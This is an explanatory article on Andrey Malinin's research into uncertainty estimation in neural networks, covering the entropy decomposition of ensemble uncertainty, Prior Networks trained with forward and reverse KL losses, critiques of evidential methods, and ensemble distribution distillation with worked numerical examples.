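# Andrey Malinin's Prior Networks and ensemble uncertainty research at Yandex

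## Data uncertainty and knowledge uncertainty, and how an ensemble separates them

Uncertainty estimation is a branch of machine learning that studies how far a model's predictions can be trusted. A classifier returns a probability for each possible class, but neural networks tend to give high probabilities even when they are wrong. Nearly even probabilities are also hard to interpret, because the input may be ambiguous or it may be unlike anything in the training data. Andrey Malinin, a researcher first at the University of Cambridge and then at the Russian internet company Yandex, developed several methods for telling these two situations apart.

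The earliest machine learning papers on Andrey Malinin's page in dblp, the computer science bibliography, date from 2016 and cover the automatic marking of spoken English, including detecting off-topic answers. Malinin's 2019 Cambridge doctorate was on uncertainty estimation, with the same application. Mark Gales, of Cambridge's engineering department, was Malinin's most frequent co-author and continued to write papers with him after Malinin moved to Yandex.

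Malinin moved from Cambridge to Yandex in the middle of the work on Prior Networks. These are neural networks that output a distribution over predictions, usually a Dirichlet distribution, instead of the single prediction an ordinary classifier gives. *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2018) introduced the idea and listed both authors only at Cambridge. The sequel, *Reverse KL-Divergence Training of Prior Networks* (Malinin and Gales, 2019), listed Malinin at Yandex, but according to a footnote the work was done at Cambridge. Later papers have a firmer link to Yandex. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (Malinin, Mlodozeniec and Gales, 2019) had one author from Yandex and two from Cambridge, and Malinin wrote the 2020 gradient boosting paper with Liudmila Prokhorenkova and Aleksei Ustimenko, all three based in Moscow. *Shifts* (Malinin, Band and colleagues,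 2021) released a dataset for testing uncertainty methods on real changes in the data, covering weather prediction, machine translation and vehicle motion.

### Noise and ignorance

Data uncertainty comes from noise or from classes that overlap. If half of all readers take a scrawled digit for a 1 and half take it for a 7, it stays ambiguous no matter how many digits a model trains on. Knowledge uncertainty arises when an input is unlike the model's training data, such as a photograph of a shoe given to a digit classifier. Much of the literature calls the two aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty. In their first paper, Malinin and Gales used a third term, "distributional uncertainty", for uncertainty caused by a mismatch between training and test data, and distinguished it from uncertainty about the model's parameters. In later papers, Malinin used the term "knowledge uncertainty".

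The distinction matters because the two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. More data of the same kind will not make the scrawled digit any clearer, so it is sensible to accept the noise or pass the case to a person. When the uncertainty comes from a lack of training data in some region, new examples from that region can help. Malinin and colleagues give the example of active learning, in which an algorithm chooses the examples that people should label next. They say it should choose inputs with high knowledge uncertainty and avoid those that are merely noisy.

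### The entropy decomposition

A single ordinary classifier cannot tell data uncertainty from knowledge uncertainty, because an even spread of probabilities looks the same whatever its cause. An ensemble can separate them by comparing several models trained for the same task, for instance from different random starting points. Its prediction is the average of theirs. The models should return similar, evenly spread probabilities on a familiar but noisy input, but they should disagree on an unfamiliar one, because no training data constrained them there.

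Entropy turns this into numbers. For class probabilities p₁ to p_K it is

H(p) = −(p₁ ln p₁ + … + p_K ln p_K),

which is zero when one class has all the probability and reaches its maximum, ln K, when all K classes are equally likely. The entropy of the ensemble's average prediction measures total uncertainty. The average of the members' separate entropies measures data uncertainty. What remains is the knowledge uncertainty:

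knowledge uncertainty = H(average prediction) − average of H(each member's prediction).

This difference is never negative, and it is zero only when all members give the same probabilities. It is called mutual information, and it equals how much one expects to learn about which member is right from seeing the input's true label. Malinin's papers credit the decomposition to Stefan Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues, who derived it for Bayesian neural networks in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning* (2017), along with a version that uses variance instead of entropy.

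An example with two ensemble members and two classes shows how the formula works. The average prediction in each row below is 50/50, so the total uncertainty is ln 2, or about 0.693.

| First member | Second member | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50/50 | 50/50 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 99/1 | 1/99 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| 70/30 | 30/70 | 0.693 | 0.611 | 0.082 |

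In the first row, every member predicts even odds, so all the uncertainty counts as data uncertainty. In the second, each member is nearly certain but they predict opposite classes, so almost all of the uncertainty is knowledge uncertainty. The members in the third row also favour opposite classes, but the formula attributes only 12% of the total to knowledge uncertainty, because mutual information stays small unless the members are both confident and opposed.

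This separation depends on the members disagreeing about inputs unlike the training data. If they all extrapolate to such an input in the same way, the mutual information is near zero, and knowledge uncertainty appears low when it should be high. Malinin and colleagues describe growing disagreement far from the training data as the aim in building an ensemble, but the formula does not guarantee it.

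Depeweg and colleagues tested the split on three small active learning problems. One procedure picked new examples by knowledge uncertainty and another by total uncertainty. After 150 rounds, they compared how well the resulting models predicted test data, measured by log-likelihood (higher is better). In a problem whose noise varied across inputs, selecting by knowledge uncertainty scored −1.79 and selecting by total uncertainty scored −1.92. The gap was wider in a simulated control task, at 1.18 against 0.57. In the remaining problem the results were almost equal (−2.04 and −2.06), because the two measures rose and fell together.

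### Scoring an uncertainty measure

The correct knowledge uncertainty of a photograph isn't known, so researchers test uncertainty measures indirectly, by checking what the measures can detect. Malinin's papers use two such tests.

One test of an uncertainty measure is whether it can detect out-of-distribution inputs, which come from a different source than the training data. The experimenter mixes them with familiar inputs and scores each input by its uncertainty. AUROC is the chance, in percent, that a randomly chosen out-of-distribution input gets a higher score than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect measure reaches 100, and guessing gives 50. A result below 50 means the measure tends to give familiar inputs the higher scores.

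The other test is error detection, scored by the prediction-rejection ratio. Suppose an expert corrects the model's predictions one by one, starting with the most uncertain. The error rate falls in a straight line if the order is random, and as fast as possible if all the wrong predictions come first. The ratio is the area between the uncertainty measure's curve and the random line, divided by the corresponding area for the perfect order and multiplied by 100, so a perfect ranking scores 100 and a random one 0.

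Total uncertainty should be the better guide to a model's errors, since these can come from noise in the data as well as from a lack of knowledge. Knowledge uncertainty should work better for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, which involve only a lack of knowledge.

### The dispute over the formula

The formula is a theorem, and its critics accept the arithmetic. They object to the labels.

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) argue in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses, which is different from ignorance. For a two-class problem, a learner that has seen no data and gives equal weight to every probability between 0 and 1 has a total uncertainty of 1. The formula assigns 0.72 of this to data uncertainty and only 0.28 to knowledge uncertainty, although one would expect nearly all of it to be knowledge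 uncertainty. Knowledge uncertainty reaches its maximum of 1 when a learner gives equal weight to only two probabilities, 0 and 1, which is the limit of the 99/1 and 1/99 pair. Yet that learner has ruled out every probability in between, so it should have less knowledge uncertainty than the one that has seen no data.

Mutual information also depends on where the members' predictions lie, not only on how far apart they are. Two members that predict 40% and 60% for one of two classes have a mutual information of 0.020, while two that predict 79% and 99%, which are just as far apart, have 0.062. Wimmer and colleagues consider this a defect because they think equal spread should mean equal knowledge uncertainty. That is debatable, because the second pair gives the other class a chance of about one in five and one in a hundred, which is a larger disagreement than the gap in percentage points suggests.

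Mutual information measures how much a learner can expect to learn from a single label, which is why it is higher for a learner torn between two certainties than for one with no idea. Bickford Smith and colleagues develop this reading in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024). They define reducible uncertainty as the drop in a model's uncertainty that unlimited new data would bring. They treat mutual information as only an estimate of that drop, because it depends on the model's current beliefs, which may be wrong. In toy problems that allow exact calculation, they fitted models to between 1 and 1,000 observations and found that the estimate could be far off. It was closer to the information that the next single observation would bring. They also object that researchers use "aleatoric" for the noise in the training data, the noise in the test data and the model's own average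 entropy, which can differ.

The data uncertainty term is also flawed, because it is an average over the same imperfect models and so reflects their lack of knowledge as well as noise in the data. Wimmer and colleagues trained networks on growing shares, from 1% to 100%, of two standard image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The noise in an image does not depend on how many other images a network was trained on, so they expected the estimate to approach its true value from below. In three cases out of four, it started high and fell. They therefore doubt that data and knowledge uncertainty should add up to total uncertainty. If total and knowledge uncertainty both start at the same maximum, before the network has seen any data, then data uncertainty must be zero at that point, even in a very noisy problem.

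In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) measured how bad the leak is on a large problem. They applied the decomposition to twelve methods on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, and compared how the two estimates ranked the test images. The rank correlation was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method, where 1 means the same order, so in practice the two estimates carried much the same information. Some correlation is inevitable, because ambiguous images are also scarcer in ImageNet and models learn less about them, but they estimated that this accounts for at most 0.45. When they paired the output of an ordinary network with a separate measure of distance from the training data, the correlation was only 0.15, so the images themselves don't make a high correlation unavoidable. However, the benchmark covers only two image collections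 and fully trained models, and the results may differ where training data are scarce and knowledge uncertainty is larger.

An ensemble's finite size is part of the problem. Mutual information cannot exceed the logarithm of the number of members, so five networks on ImageNet can have a knowledge uncertainty of at most 1.61, while the total can reach 6.91. Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition*, found that no set of class probabilities can produce large parts of the range people assume for the two measures. When a model is highly confident, data uncertainty must be the larger of the two. They use this to help explain why knowledge uncertainty shrinks as networks grow. They also find that larger ensembles ease the problem, though each added member is another network to train and run.

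*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) disputes the common definition of epistemic uncertainty as the uncertainty that more data would remove. It also proves that sound training of the individual members can destroy an ensemble's signal of knowledge uncertainty. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Tomov and colleagues that existing estimators do little better than chance when the data are appreciably noisy, and uses a variance measure for each class instead.

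Despite these criticisms, the review *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (July 2026) still describes the formula as standard for active learning, for deciding when a model should decline to answer, and for detecting out-of-distribution inputs. The argument for keeping it is that these applications need a useful ranking of inputs, but not exact amounts of uncertainty. Active learning experiments by Bickford Smith and colleagues offer some support for this. Mutual information chose better examples than total entropy did, although it estimated the long-run drop in uncertainty less accurately. Their explanation is that active learning adds only a few labels at a time, so the information gained from the next label matters most.

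Malinin's own experiments also show that knowledge uncertainty doesn't merely duplicate total uncertainty. In *Uncertainty in Gradient Boosting via Ensembles*, Malinin, Prokhorenkova and Ustimenko (2020) scored both measures on Adult, a standard set of census records, with an ensemble of ten models. Total uncertainty was better at finding errors, with a prediction-rejection ratio of 72 compared with 49 for knowledge uncertainty. But it was hardly better than guessing at finding out-of-distribution inputs, with an AUROC of 52 compared with 89 for knowledge uncertainty.

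The inputs to detect in that test, however, came from an unrelated dataset and were very unlike census records. Mucsányi and colleagues set the harder task of detecting ordinary ImageNet photographs with moderate blur, noise and similar corruptions. The measures of disagreement were often not the best detectors on this task. Their strongest ensemble method did only about as well as a single ordinary network when they scored it by mutual information. The ranking defence is therefore well supported for inputs far from the training data, but much less so for inputs just outside it.

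## Prior Networks: one network that predicts a distribution over predictions

Prior Networks are meant to avoid two drawbacks of ensembles, the extra computation that several models require and the risk that those models agree on unfamiliar inputs. An ensemble's predictions for an input form a cloud of points, which spreads out as the models disagree more. A Prior Network outputs the position and spread of such a cloud in a single run, and Malinin and Gales trained it to give a wide spread for inputs unlike the training data.

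### The Dirichlet distribution

For a problem with K classes, a Prior Network outputs K positive numbers, α₁ to α_K, which are the concentrations of a Dirichlet distribution. The density of this distribution at the class probabilities p₁ to p_K is proportional to

p₁^(α₁ − 1) × … × p_K^(α_K − 1).

The network's prediction is the average of the distribution, which gives class c the probability α_c/α₀, where α₀ is the sum of the concentrations. The prediction therefore depends only on the proportions of the concentrations. A larger sum makes the prediction firmer, because the distribution is narrower around its average. When every concentration is 1, all the exponents are zero and the distribution is flat, so every set of class probabilities is equally likely.

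Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen (2021), in *Prior and Posterior Networks*, a survey of such methods, describe how observations change a Dirichlet distribution. Each new example of a class adds 1 to that class's concentration. Starting from the flat distribution, (100, 100, 100) is thus the belief of someone who has seen 99 examples of each class, and (1, 1, 1) the belief of someone who has seen none. Both predict one third for each class, but mutual information separates them:

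| Concentrations | Prediction | Total uncertainty | Data uncertainty | Knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101, 1, 1 | 98%, 1%, 1% | 0.109 | 0.101 | 0.008 |
| 100, 100, 100 | one third each | 1.099 | 1.095 | 0.003 |
| 1, 1, 1 | one third each | 1.099 | 0.833 | 0.265 |

The first row is a confident prediction, the second a familiar but ambiguous input, and the third an unfamiliar one. Even in the third row, the formula assigns three quarters of the total to data uncertainty, a behaviour that Wimmer and colleagues criticise. The third value in the last column is far above the other two, which is what matters for detection.

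Prior Networks need no new architecture. An ordinary classifier already computes one positive number per class and divides each by their sum to get probabilities. The usual training loss depends only on those probabilities, so the sum can take any value and carries no reliable information. Malinin and Gales changed the loss so that it also depends on the sum.

### Three kinds of uncertainty, then two

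In 2018 Malinin and Gales split uncertainty into three parts, one for each factor in this expression:

P(class | input, data) = ∫∫ P(class | p) · P(p | input, θ) · P(θ | data) dp dθ.

From right to left, the terms represent model, distributional and data uncertainty. Model uncertainty is about which network parameters θ are correct, and it shrinks as the training set grows. Distributional uncertainty is about which class probabilities p apply to this input, and the Dirichlet distribution expresses it. Data uncertainty is the uncertainty that remains when p is known.

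A full treatment would need an ensemble of Prior Networks. For simplicity, Malinin and Gales used one network, which removed model uncertainty from the calculation. They assumed that a single set of parameters is good enough with suitable regularisation and enough data. Their 2019 paper kept only data and knowledge uncertainty, and measured knowledge uncertainty by the mutual information of the Dirichlet distribution. Using these two categories makes Prior Networks easy to compare with ensembles, but it hides that a single network leaves out model uncertainty, the one term that was supposed to shrink with more data.

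### Training on hand-set targets

A labelled dataset gives a class for each image but no target Dirichlet distribution, so the experimenter has to choose one. In a three-class problem, the target for an image of class 1 might have parameters (101, 1, 1). The target for an out-of-distribution example is the flat Dirichlet, with parameters (1, 1, 1). Training reduces the KL divergence between the network's output distribution and these targets.

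The method therefore needs training examples labelled as out-of-distribution. Nobody has a representative sample of all the inputs a model might receive, so Malinin and Gales used substitutes. For MNIST, they generated artificial images with a simple statistical model. For CIFAR-10, they used CIFAR-100, a collection of similar photographs of other kinds of objects.

The CIFAR-10 Prior Network was then tested on detecting images from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. It reached an AUROC of 98.5, compared with 90.8 for a plain network and 90.6 for Monte Carlo dropout, which imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with random units switched off. On TinyImageNet, whose photographs are closer to those in CIFAR-10, the scores were 94.6, 88.7 and 89.2. The comparison was uneven, since only the Prior Network had trained on photographs from outside CIFAR-10. The Prior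 Network did no better than the plain network at detecting its own errors (92.2 against 92.4).

These results also provide little evidence about separating the two kinds of uncertainty, because the total entropy of the Prior Network's prediction scored 98.2 on SVHN, almost as high as the best measure. The classes in CIFAR-10 are distinct, so nearly all high uncertainty comes from unfamiliar images. Malinin and Gales therefore added heavy random noise to MNIST in training and testing, and used handwritten characters from the Omniglot collection as the unfamiliar images.

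In this harder test they compared mutual information with differential entropy, which applies the entropy formula to the density of the Dirichlet distribution itself:

−∫ f(p) ln f(p) dp, where f is the density.

Differential entropy is highest when the distribution is flat, and it can be negative. For the three rows of the table above, it is −7.27, −4.52 and −0.69. On noisy MNIST, differential entropy had an AUROC of 99.8, while mutual information had 22.3, far worse than guessing, because the network's knowledge uncertainty, as measured by mutual information, was higher for familiar digits than for foreign characters.

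### From forward to reverse KL divergence

The cause was probably the training loss, which Malinin and Gales replaced in 2019. The KL divergence of distribution q from distribution p is the average of ln(p/q) over p. In the forward version, p is the target and q is the network's output, and the reverse version swaps them. The forward divergence is large when the output has little density where the target has a lot, so the output must spread to cover all of the target. The reverse divergence is large when the output has density where the target has almost none.

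Suppose an input belongs to class 1 half the time and to class 2 half the time. In the training set, half of such inputs then have the target (101, 1, 1) and half have (1, 101, 1). Under the forward loss, the combined target is the average of the two densities, which has one peak near certainty for class 1 and another near certainty for class 2. No single Dirichlet distribution has that shape. The closest fit is about (0.28, 0.28, 0.17), whose parameters have an even lower sum than those of the flat distribution. It gives class 3 a probability of 23%, although class 3 never occurs.

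This fit has a mutual information of about 0.62, more than twice the flat distribution's 0.265, so an ambiguous input of a familiar kind is rated as more unfamiliar than a foreign one. Its differential entropy is about −4.3, well below the flat distribution's, so this measure still ranks the two correctly. That matches the pattern on noisy MNIST. Malinin and Gales found the same fault in an artificial problem with three overlapping classes, where forward training produced higher mutual information along the class boundaries than outside the data.

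The reverse loss combines the two targets by multiplication instead of addition. For Dirichlet distributions, this amounts to averaging the concentrations, which gives (51, 51, 1). This distribution has a single peak at nearly even odds between classes 1 and 2 and a mutual information of only 0.009, as it should for a familiar but ambiguous input.

The reverse loss cut the error rate on CIFAR-10 from 14.7% to 7.5%, compared with 8.0% for an ordinary network and 6.6% for an ensemble of five. This drop overstates the practical gain, because the 2018 network had an error rate of 8.5% when trained with the ordinary classification loss as well, and the 2019 comparison left that loss out. The reverse loss made that addition unnecessary. It also worked with more classes, giving an error rate of 28.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 30.4% for an ordinary network.

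Malinin and Gales then compared the new networks with the ensemble at detecting out-of-distribution images, using mutual information for both (AUROC):

| Training data | Images to detect | Ensemble of five | Prior Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 89.5 | 98.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | LSUN (scenes) | 93.2 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | TinyImageNet | 90.3 | 95.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 78.9 | 84.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | LSUN (scenes) | 85.6 | 100.0 |
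| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 76.5 | 57.8 |

The last row shows the method's main limit. The CIFAR-100 network was trained with TinyImageNet as its out-of-distribution examples, but it did not learn to recognise CIFAR-10 photographs as out-of-distribution. Malinin and Gales attributed this to the choice of examples and to how poorly the classifier had learned its own classes. The ensemble did much better without any out-of-distribution examples, so the method's good results elsewhere in the table may depend on how well the chosen examples suit the test.

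In the same paper, they trained Prior Networks to give high uncertainty on images altered to fool a classifier, and found that attackers then needed more computation to change a prediction without being detected.

### Evidential deep learning and Posterior Networks

Murat Sensoy and colleagues developed a similar method in parallel and published it in 2018 as "evidential deep learning". They started from the theory of evidence, a branch of mathematics that can assign belief to "I don't know" as well as to the possible answers. Their network also outputs a Dirichlet distribution, and a flat one represents a lack of evidence. Training needs no out-of-distribution examples. Instead, the loss adds a penalty for moving away from the flat distribution to the expected squared error on the labels, so in principle the network becomes confident only where this reduces the error by more than it increases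 the penalty.

The name "evidential deep learning" now covers the whole family, including Prior Networks. Ulmer and colleagues illustrate its appeal with a small dataset of iris flowers from three species. They tested each model on a flower whose measurements were far from all the training examples. An ensemble of 50 networks and a dropout model both leaned towards two of the species, while the evidential network returned an almost flat distribution. This is one hand-picked point in a toy problem, but it shows how an ensemble can fail when its members extrapolate in the same way.

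Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann (2020), in *Posterior Network*, objected that Prior Networks use arbitrary targets and assume that out-of-distribution data is available in training. Their alternative treats concentrations as counts. The network first compresses an image into a few numbers. A normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates probability densities, then measures how common such numbers are among the training images of each class. The method multiplies this density by the number of training images in the class to get a "pseudo-count", which it adds to a starting concentration of 1. Far from the training data, the density should fall towards zero, leaving the flat distribution without training on out-of-distribution examples.

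That works only if the compression keeps foreign images apart from familiar ones. In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) trained a Posterior Network that compressed each image to two numbers, so that they could plot the result. The density estimate gave high uncertainty in empty regions, as intended. But the foreign images landed in the same region as the familiar ones, so they received low uncertainty.

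### The objection to learning ignorance from labels

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) make a deeper criticism, which applies to Prior Networks and most of their successors. A network can learn class probabilities from labels. If a coin lands heads 70% of the time, predicting 70% minimises the usual losses on average. Knowledge uncertainty can't be learned in the same way, because the coin has only one true probability. A distribution over possible probabilities describes the learner's beliefs, and the tosses contain no examples of those.

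Bengs and colleagues show that if a network learns such a distribution from labels by minimizing the average error over it, the best strategy is to put all the density on one point. After ten tosses with seven heads, that point is a probability of exactly 70%, just as it would be after ten million tosses with the same share of heads. A penalty for leaving the flat distribution prevents this, but the penalty's weight then determines how spread out the learned distribution is. In a simulation, they kept the evidence fixed at ten tosses of a fair coin and measured the spread on a scale from 0 (a single point) to about 10 (flat). The spread was 0 with a weight of 0.00001, 7.4 with a weight of 0.1 and 9.6 with a weight of 1.

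Shen and colleagues dispute two of the proofs in that paper, because they take the differential entropy of a single point to be 0 when it is minus infinity. One of the theorems fails as a result. But they replace the argument with a stronger one, which covers reverse-KL Prior Networks, Posterior Networks and several other methods at once. They prove that the losses of these methods are equivalent apart from the use of out-of-distribution data, and that with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the output for a familiar input approaches

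(1, …, 1) + ν × (true class probabilities),

where ν is a number that the experimenter sets.

This is the same averaging that gives (51, 51, 1) in the example above, with ν = 100. Malinin and Gales presented it as a merit because it gets the class proportions right. Shen and colleagues point out that the parameters always sum to ν plus the number of classes, however many examples the network has seen. Raising ν from 100 to 1,000 in the example would cut the mutual information from 0.009 to 0.0009 with no new training images. When Shen and colleagues trained four of these methods on growing amounts of real data, test accuracy rose but the average knowledge uncertainty stayed almost constant. The estimate of data uncertainty also changed with the setting, although the noise in the images did not.

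Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) proposed a different test in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* They draw many training sets of the same size from the same source, train an ordinary network on each, and use the spread of the predictions as a reference for what the epistemic uncertainty should be. In an artificial two-class problem with 100 such training sets, they compared this reference with the output of evidential networks. The two differed substantially, especially in the region without training data, and changing the weight of the penalty did not bring them much closer. They describe that weight as setting an "uncertainty budget" for the training data. They acknowledge that their reference is also a choice, because it depends on the type of network and how one trains it.

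The methods can still be useful for detection despite both results. Jürgens and colleagues accept that detecting out-of-distribution inputs requires only a correct ranking, and suggest that this is why evidential methods do well at it. The limit that Shen and colleagues derive applies to familiar inputs, and a flat target for foreign examples can still push the sum of the concentrations lower for those examples. Shen and colleagues conclude that these networks are best understood as out-of-distribution detectors, with that sum as the score. In support, they found that detection was about as good when they replaced the reverse KL divergence with a squared error between the logarithms of the outputs and the targets. Detection also improved as they raised ν, so tuning for detection will produce networks that assign very little uncertainty to familiar inputs, whatever the size of the training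 set.

It is unclear how well Prior Networks detect out-of-distribution images. When Shen and colleagues retrained the reverse-KL Prior Network on CIFAR-10, mutual information scored 72.6 on SVHN, compared with 98.2 in the original paper. Belief Matching, a related method that uses no out-of-distribution images, reached 97.5. Shen and colleagues attribute the poor result to batch normalisation, a common component that rescales a network's internal values using the other images in the same batch, and removing it improved the scores. The rerun may not show every method at its best, since a successor to Posterior Networks scored only 17.8 in the same test. Still, a drop of about 26 points after a routine change of architecture makes the Prior Network hard to rely on.

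Shen and colleagues trace the problem to Malinin and Gales's 2018 simplification, which replaced the distribution over parameters with a single network. They argue that knowledge uncertainty has to come from the variation between models that the same data could have produced. In a 2023 follow-up, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman argued that virtually no loss would reward a network for representing its knowledge uncertainty correctly. Shen and colleagues reply that this holds for losses that compare the output with labels, but not when a suitable target distribution is available. Malinin and Gales had made a related point in 2019, that the forward KL divergence would be a sensible loss after all if one had samples from the correct distribution for every input. The predictions of an ensemble can serve as such samples.

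## Ensemble distribution distillation: training one network to reproduce an ensemble's disagreement

An ensemble of M networks takes M times as much computation to run as a single network. The usual remedy is distillation, in which one network, the student, learns to reproduce the ensemble's average prediction. The student keeps much of the gain in accuracy but loses the disagreement, because very different ensembles can have the same average. For example, two networks that predict 99/1 and 1/99 have the same average as two that both predict 50/50.

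Malinin and colleagues introduced ensemble distribution distillation to preserve an ensemble's disagreement as well as its average prediction. The student is a Prior Network trained on the separate predictions of all the members, and the mean and spread of its Dirichlet distribution should match those of the ensemble. Unlike the original training of Prior Networks, this method doesn't require people to set targets by hand or specify which inputs are out-of-distribution. The members' predictions also give the student examples of class probabilities, which labels don't provide. However, the method doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because the ensemble has to be trained first.

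### Fitting a Dirichlet distribution to the members

The experimenter first runs every member on every training input and stores the class probabilities. For each input, the student outputs concentrations α₁ to α_K, and training raises the density that this Dirichlet distribution gives to the stored predictions. This is maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit a distribution to samples. The loss for one input is

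−ln Γ(α₀) + Σ ln Γ(α_c) − Σ (α_c − 1) × (average of ln p_c over the members).

The sums run over the classes, α₀ is the sum of the concentrations, and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. For two members that predict 70/30 and 30/70, the loss is lowest at concentrations of about (3.1, 3.1). That distribution has a mutual information of 0.074, close to the pair's 0.082.

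Real ensembles are harder to fit because their members are often almost certain about their training images, while the untrained student gives almost no density to such extreme predictions. Malinin and colleagues therefore soften both the ensemble and the student at first by dividing their logits (a network's raw outputs before conversion to probabilities) by a temperature. At a temperature of 10, a prediction of 99%, 0.5% and 0.5% becomes 46%, 27% and 27%. For CIFAR-100, they kept the temperature at 10 for 75 passes through the training images, lowered it steadily to 1 over the next 75, and left it there for the last 50. Distillation worked well only with a starting temperature of at least 5.

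### Results with 100 networks

The main experiment used ensembles of 100 networks that differed only in their random seeds. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100, with LSUN scenes as the out-of-distribution images:

| Model | Error rate (%) | AUROC, total uncertainty | AUROC, knowledge uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary network | 30.4 | 75.6 | – |
| Ensemble of 100 | 26.3 | 82.4 | 88.4 |
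| Student of the average | 28.0 | 73.8 | – |
| Student of the distribution | 27.9 | 80.6 | 83.8 |
| The same, with extra images | 28.0 | 83.6 | 86.5 |

Both kinds of student recovered more than half of the ensemble's gain in accuracy. Only the student trained on the distribution of the ensemble's predictions also improved detection, while the one trained on their average did slightly worse at it than an ordinary network.

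The extra images in the last row came from CIFAR-10, without labels. Malinin and colleagues ran the ensemble on them and added its predictions to the training set, so the student could learn how the members behave on unfamiliar photographs. They also gave these images to a label-trained Prior Network as its out-of-distribution examples. Using knowledge uncertainty to detect TinyImageNet photographs, the Prior Network scored only 72.7, compared with 80.5 for the student. They concede that CIFAR-10 was a poor choice for the Prior Network, but the student did well with the same images, which suggests that distillation depends less on choosing them well.

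Malinin and colleagues found that the method gave better results with 20 ensemble members than with five, but they saw no clear gain beyond 20, so a hundred members were more than it needed.

### Where the student departs from the ensemble

Malinin and colleagues plotted the student's uncertainty at every point in an artificial problem with three noisy spiral arms, one per class. Its data uncertainty was correctly high where the arms overlapped. Far from the data, however, it had patches of low knowledge uncertainty that the ensemble did not have. The student had been trained on the ensemble's predictions only at training points, where the members agree more than they do on new data, and nothing constrained it elsewhere. Adding a ring of distant points, with the ensemble's predictions for them, removed most of the problem. A distilled network can thus extrapolate confidently to inputs unlike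 its training data, which is the failure it was meant to avoid.

The other limit is the shape of the Dirichlet distribution. For two members that predict 99/1 and 1/99, the best fit is about (0.24, 0.24), which has a mutual information of 0.43 instead of the pair's 0.64. About a third of the knowledge uncertainty has become data uncertainty. On unfamiliar photographs, by contrast, Malinin and colleagues found that the student was more uncertain than the ensemble. They suggest that the members' predictions form several clusters or a crescent, and that maximum likelihood stretches the Dirichlet distribution to cover them all. The mismatch did little harm to detection but affected calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 4.9 percentage points for the student, 1.2 for the ensemble and 9.3 for a single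 network.

### Hydra and regression

*Hydra* (Tran, Veeling and colleagues, 2020) avoids the Dirichlet assumption by giving the student a separate output branch, or head, for each ensemble member. The heads share most of the network, and each learns to copy one member, so the entropy decomposition applies to their predictions as it does to the ensemble's.

Their comparison on CIFAR-10, with an ensemble of 50, gave mixed results. Hydra was 89.9% accurate, compared with 87.3% for the distilled Prior Network and 92.3% for the ensemble. But the average mutual information on test images was 0.106 for the ensemble, 0.028 for the Prior Network and 0.007 for Hydra, so Hydra's heads agreed with one another far more than the ensemble's members did. Hydra also needed 13% of the ensemble's computation, compared with 2% for the Prior Network. *Simple Regularisation for Uncertainty-Aware Knowledge Distillation*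 (2022) criticises Hydra's multi-step training and proposes a version that adds a term to the loss to reward diversity among the heads. It also objects that the Prior Network student needs extra data and works only for classification.

*Regression Prior Networks* (Malinin, Chervontsev and colleagues, 2020) had already extended the method to regression, which predicts quantities instead of classes. The student network outputs a Normal-Wishart distribution, which describes a spread of possible means and variances. When it estimated distances from single photographs of roads, its typical (root-mean-square) error was 3.37 metres, compared with 3.36 for an ensemble of five networks and 3.55 for one network.

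### Why many classes broke the method

The original loss failed on problems with many classes. In *Scaling Ensemble Distribution Distillation to Many Classes with Proxy Targets*, Ryabinin, Malinin and Gales (2021) could not get it to start converging on ImageNet or machine translation. They traced the failure to the loss's gradient, which determines how strongly training adjusts each output.

Suppose there are 1,000 classes, the student starts with a flat distribution, and an ensemble member gives one class a probability of 99.99% and divides the rest equally. Under the usual classification loss, the gradient for each class is the difference between the predicted and target probabilities. This is about 1 in size for the likely class and 0.001 for each of the others, so training concentrates on the likely class. The Dirichlet loss uses the logarithms of the member's probabilities, which are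 largest in size for the least likely classes. Its gradient is about 7.5 in size for the likely class and 8.6 for each of the 999 others, so training mostly works to match tiny probabilities that hardly matter.

Ryabinin and colleagues replaced the members' separate predictions with a single target, a "proxy" Dirichlet distribution. Its proportions come from the ensemble's average prediction, and the sum of its concentrations comes from the disagreement:

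sum = (K − 1) / (2 × reverse mutual information).

Ordinary mutual information is the average KL divergence of the ensemble's prediction from each member's, with the average taken over the member's probabilities. Reverse mutual information takes it over the ensemble's probabilities instead:

reverse mutual information = Σ p̄_c × (ln p̄_c − average of ln p_c over the members),

where p̄_c is the ensemble's probability for class c. More disagreement gives a smaller sum and hence a wider target. Ryabinin and colleagues then add 1 to every concentration, for stability, and train the student with the reverse KL divergence. The gradient of that loss contains the differences between the concentrations themselves, which are large for likely classes and small for unlikely ones. The forward KL divergence would bring the original problem back.

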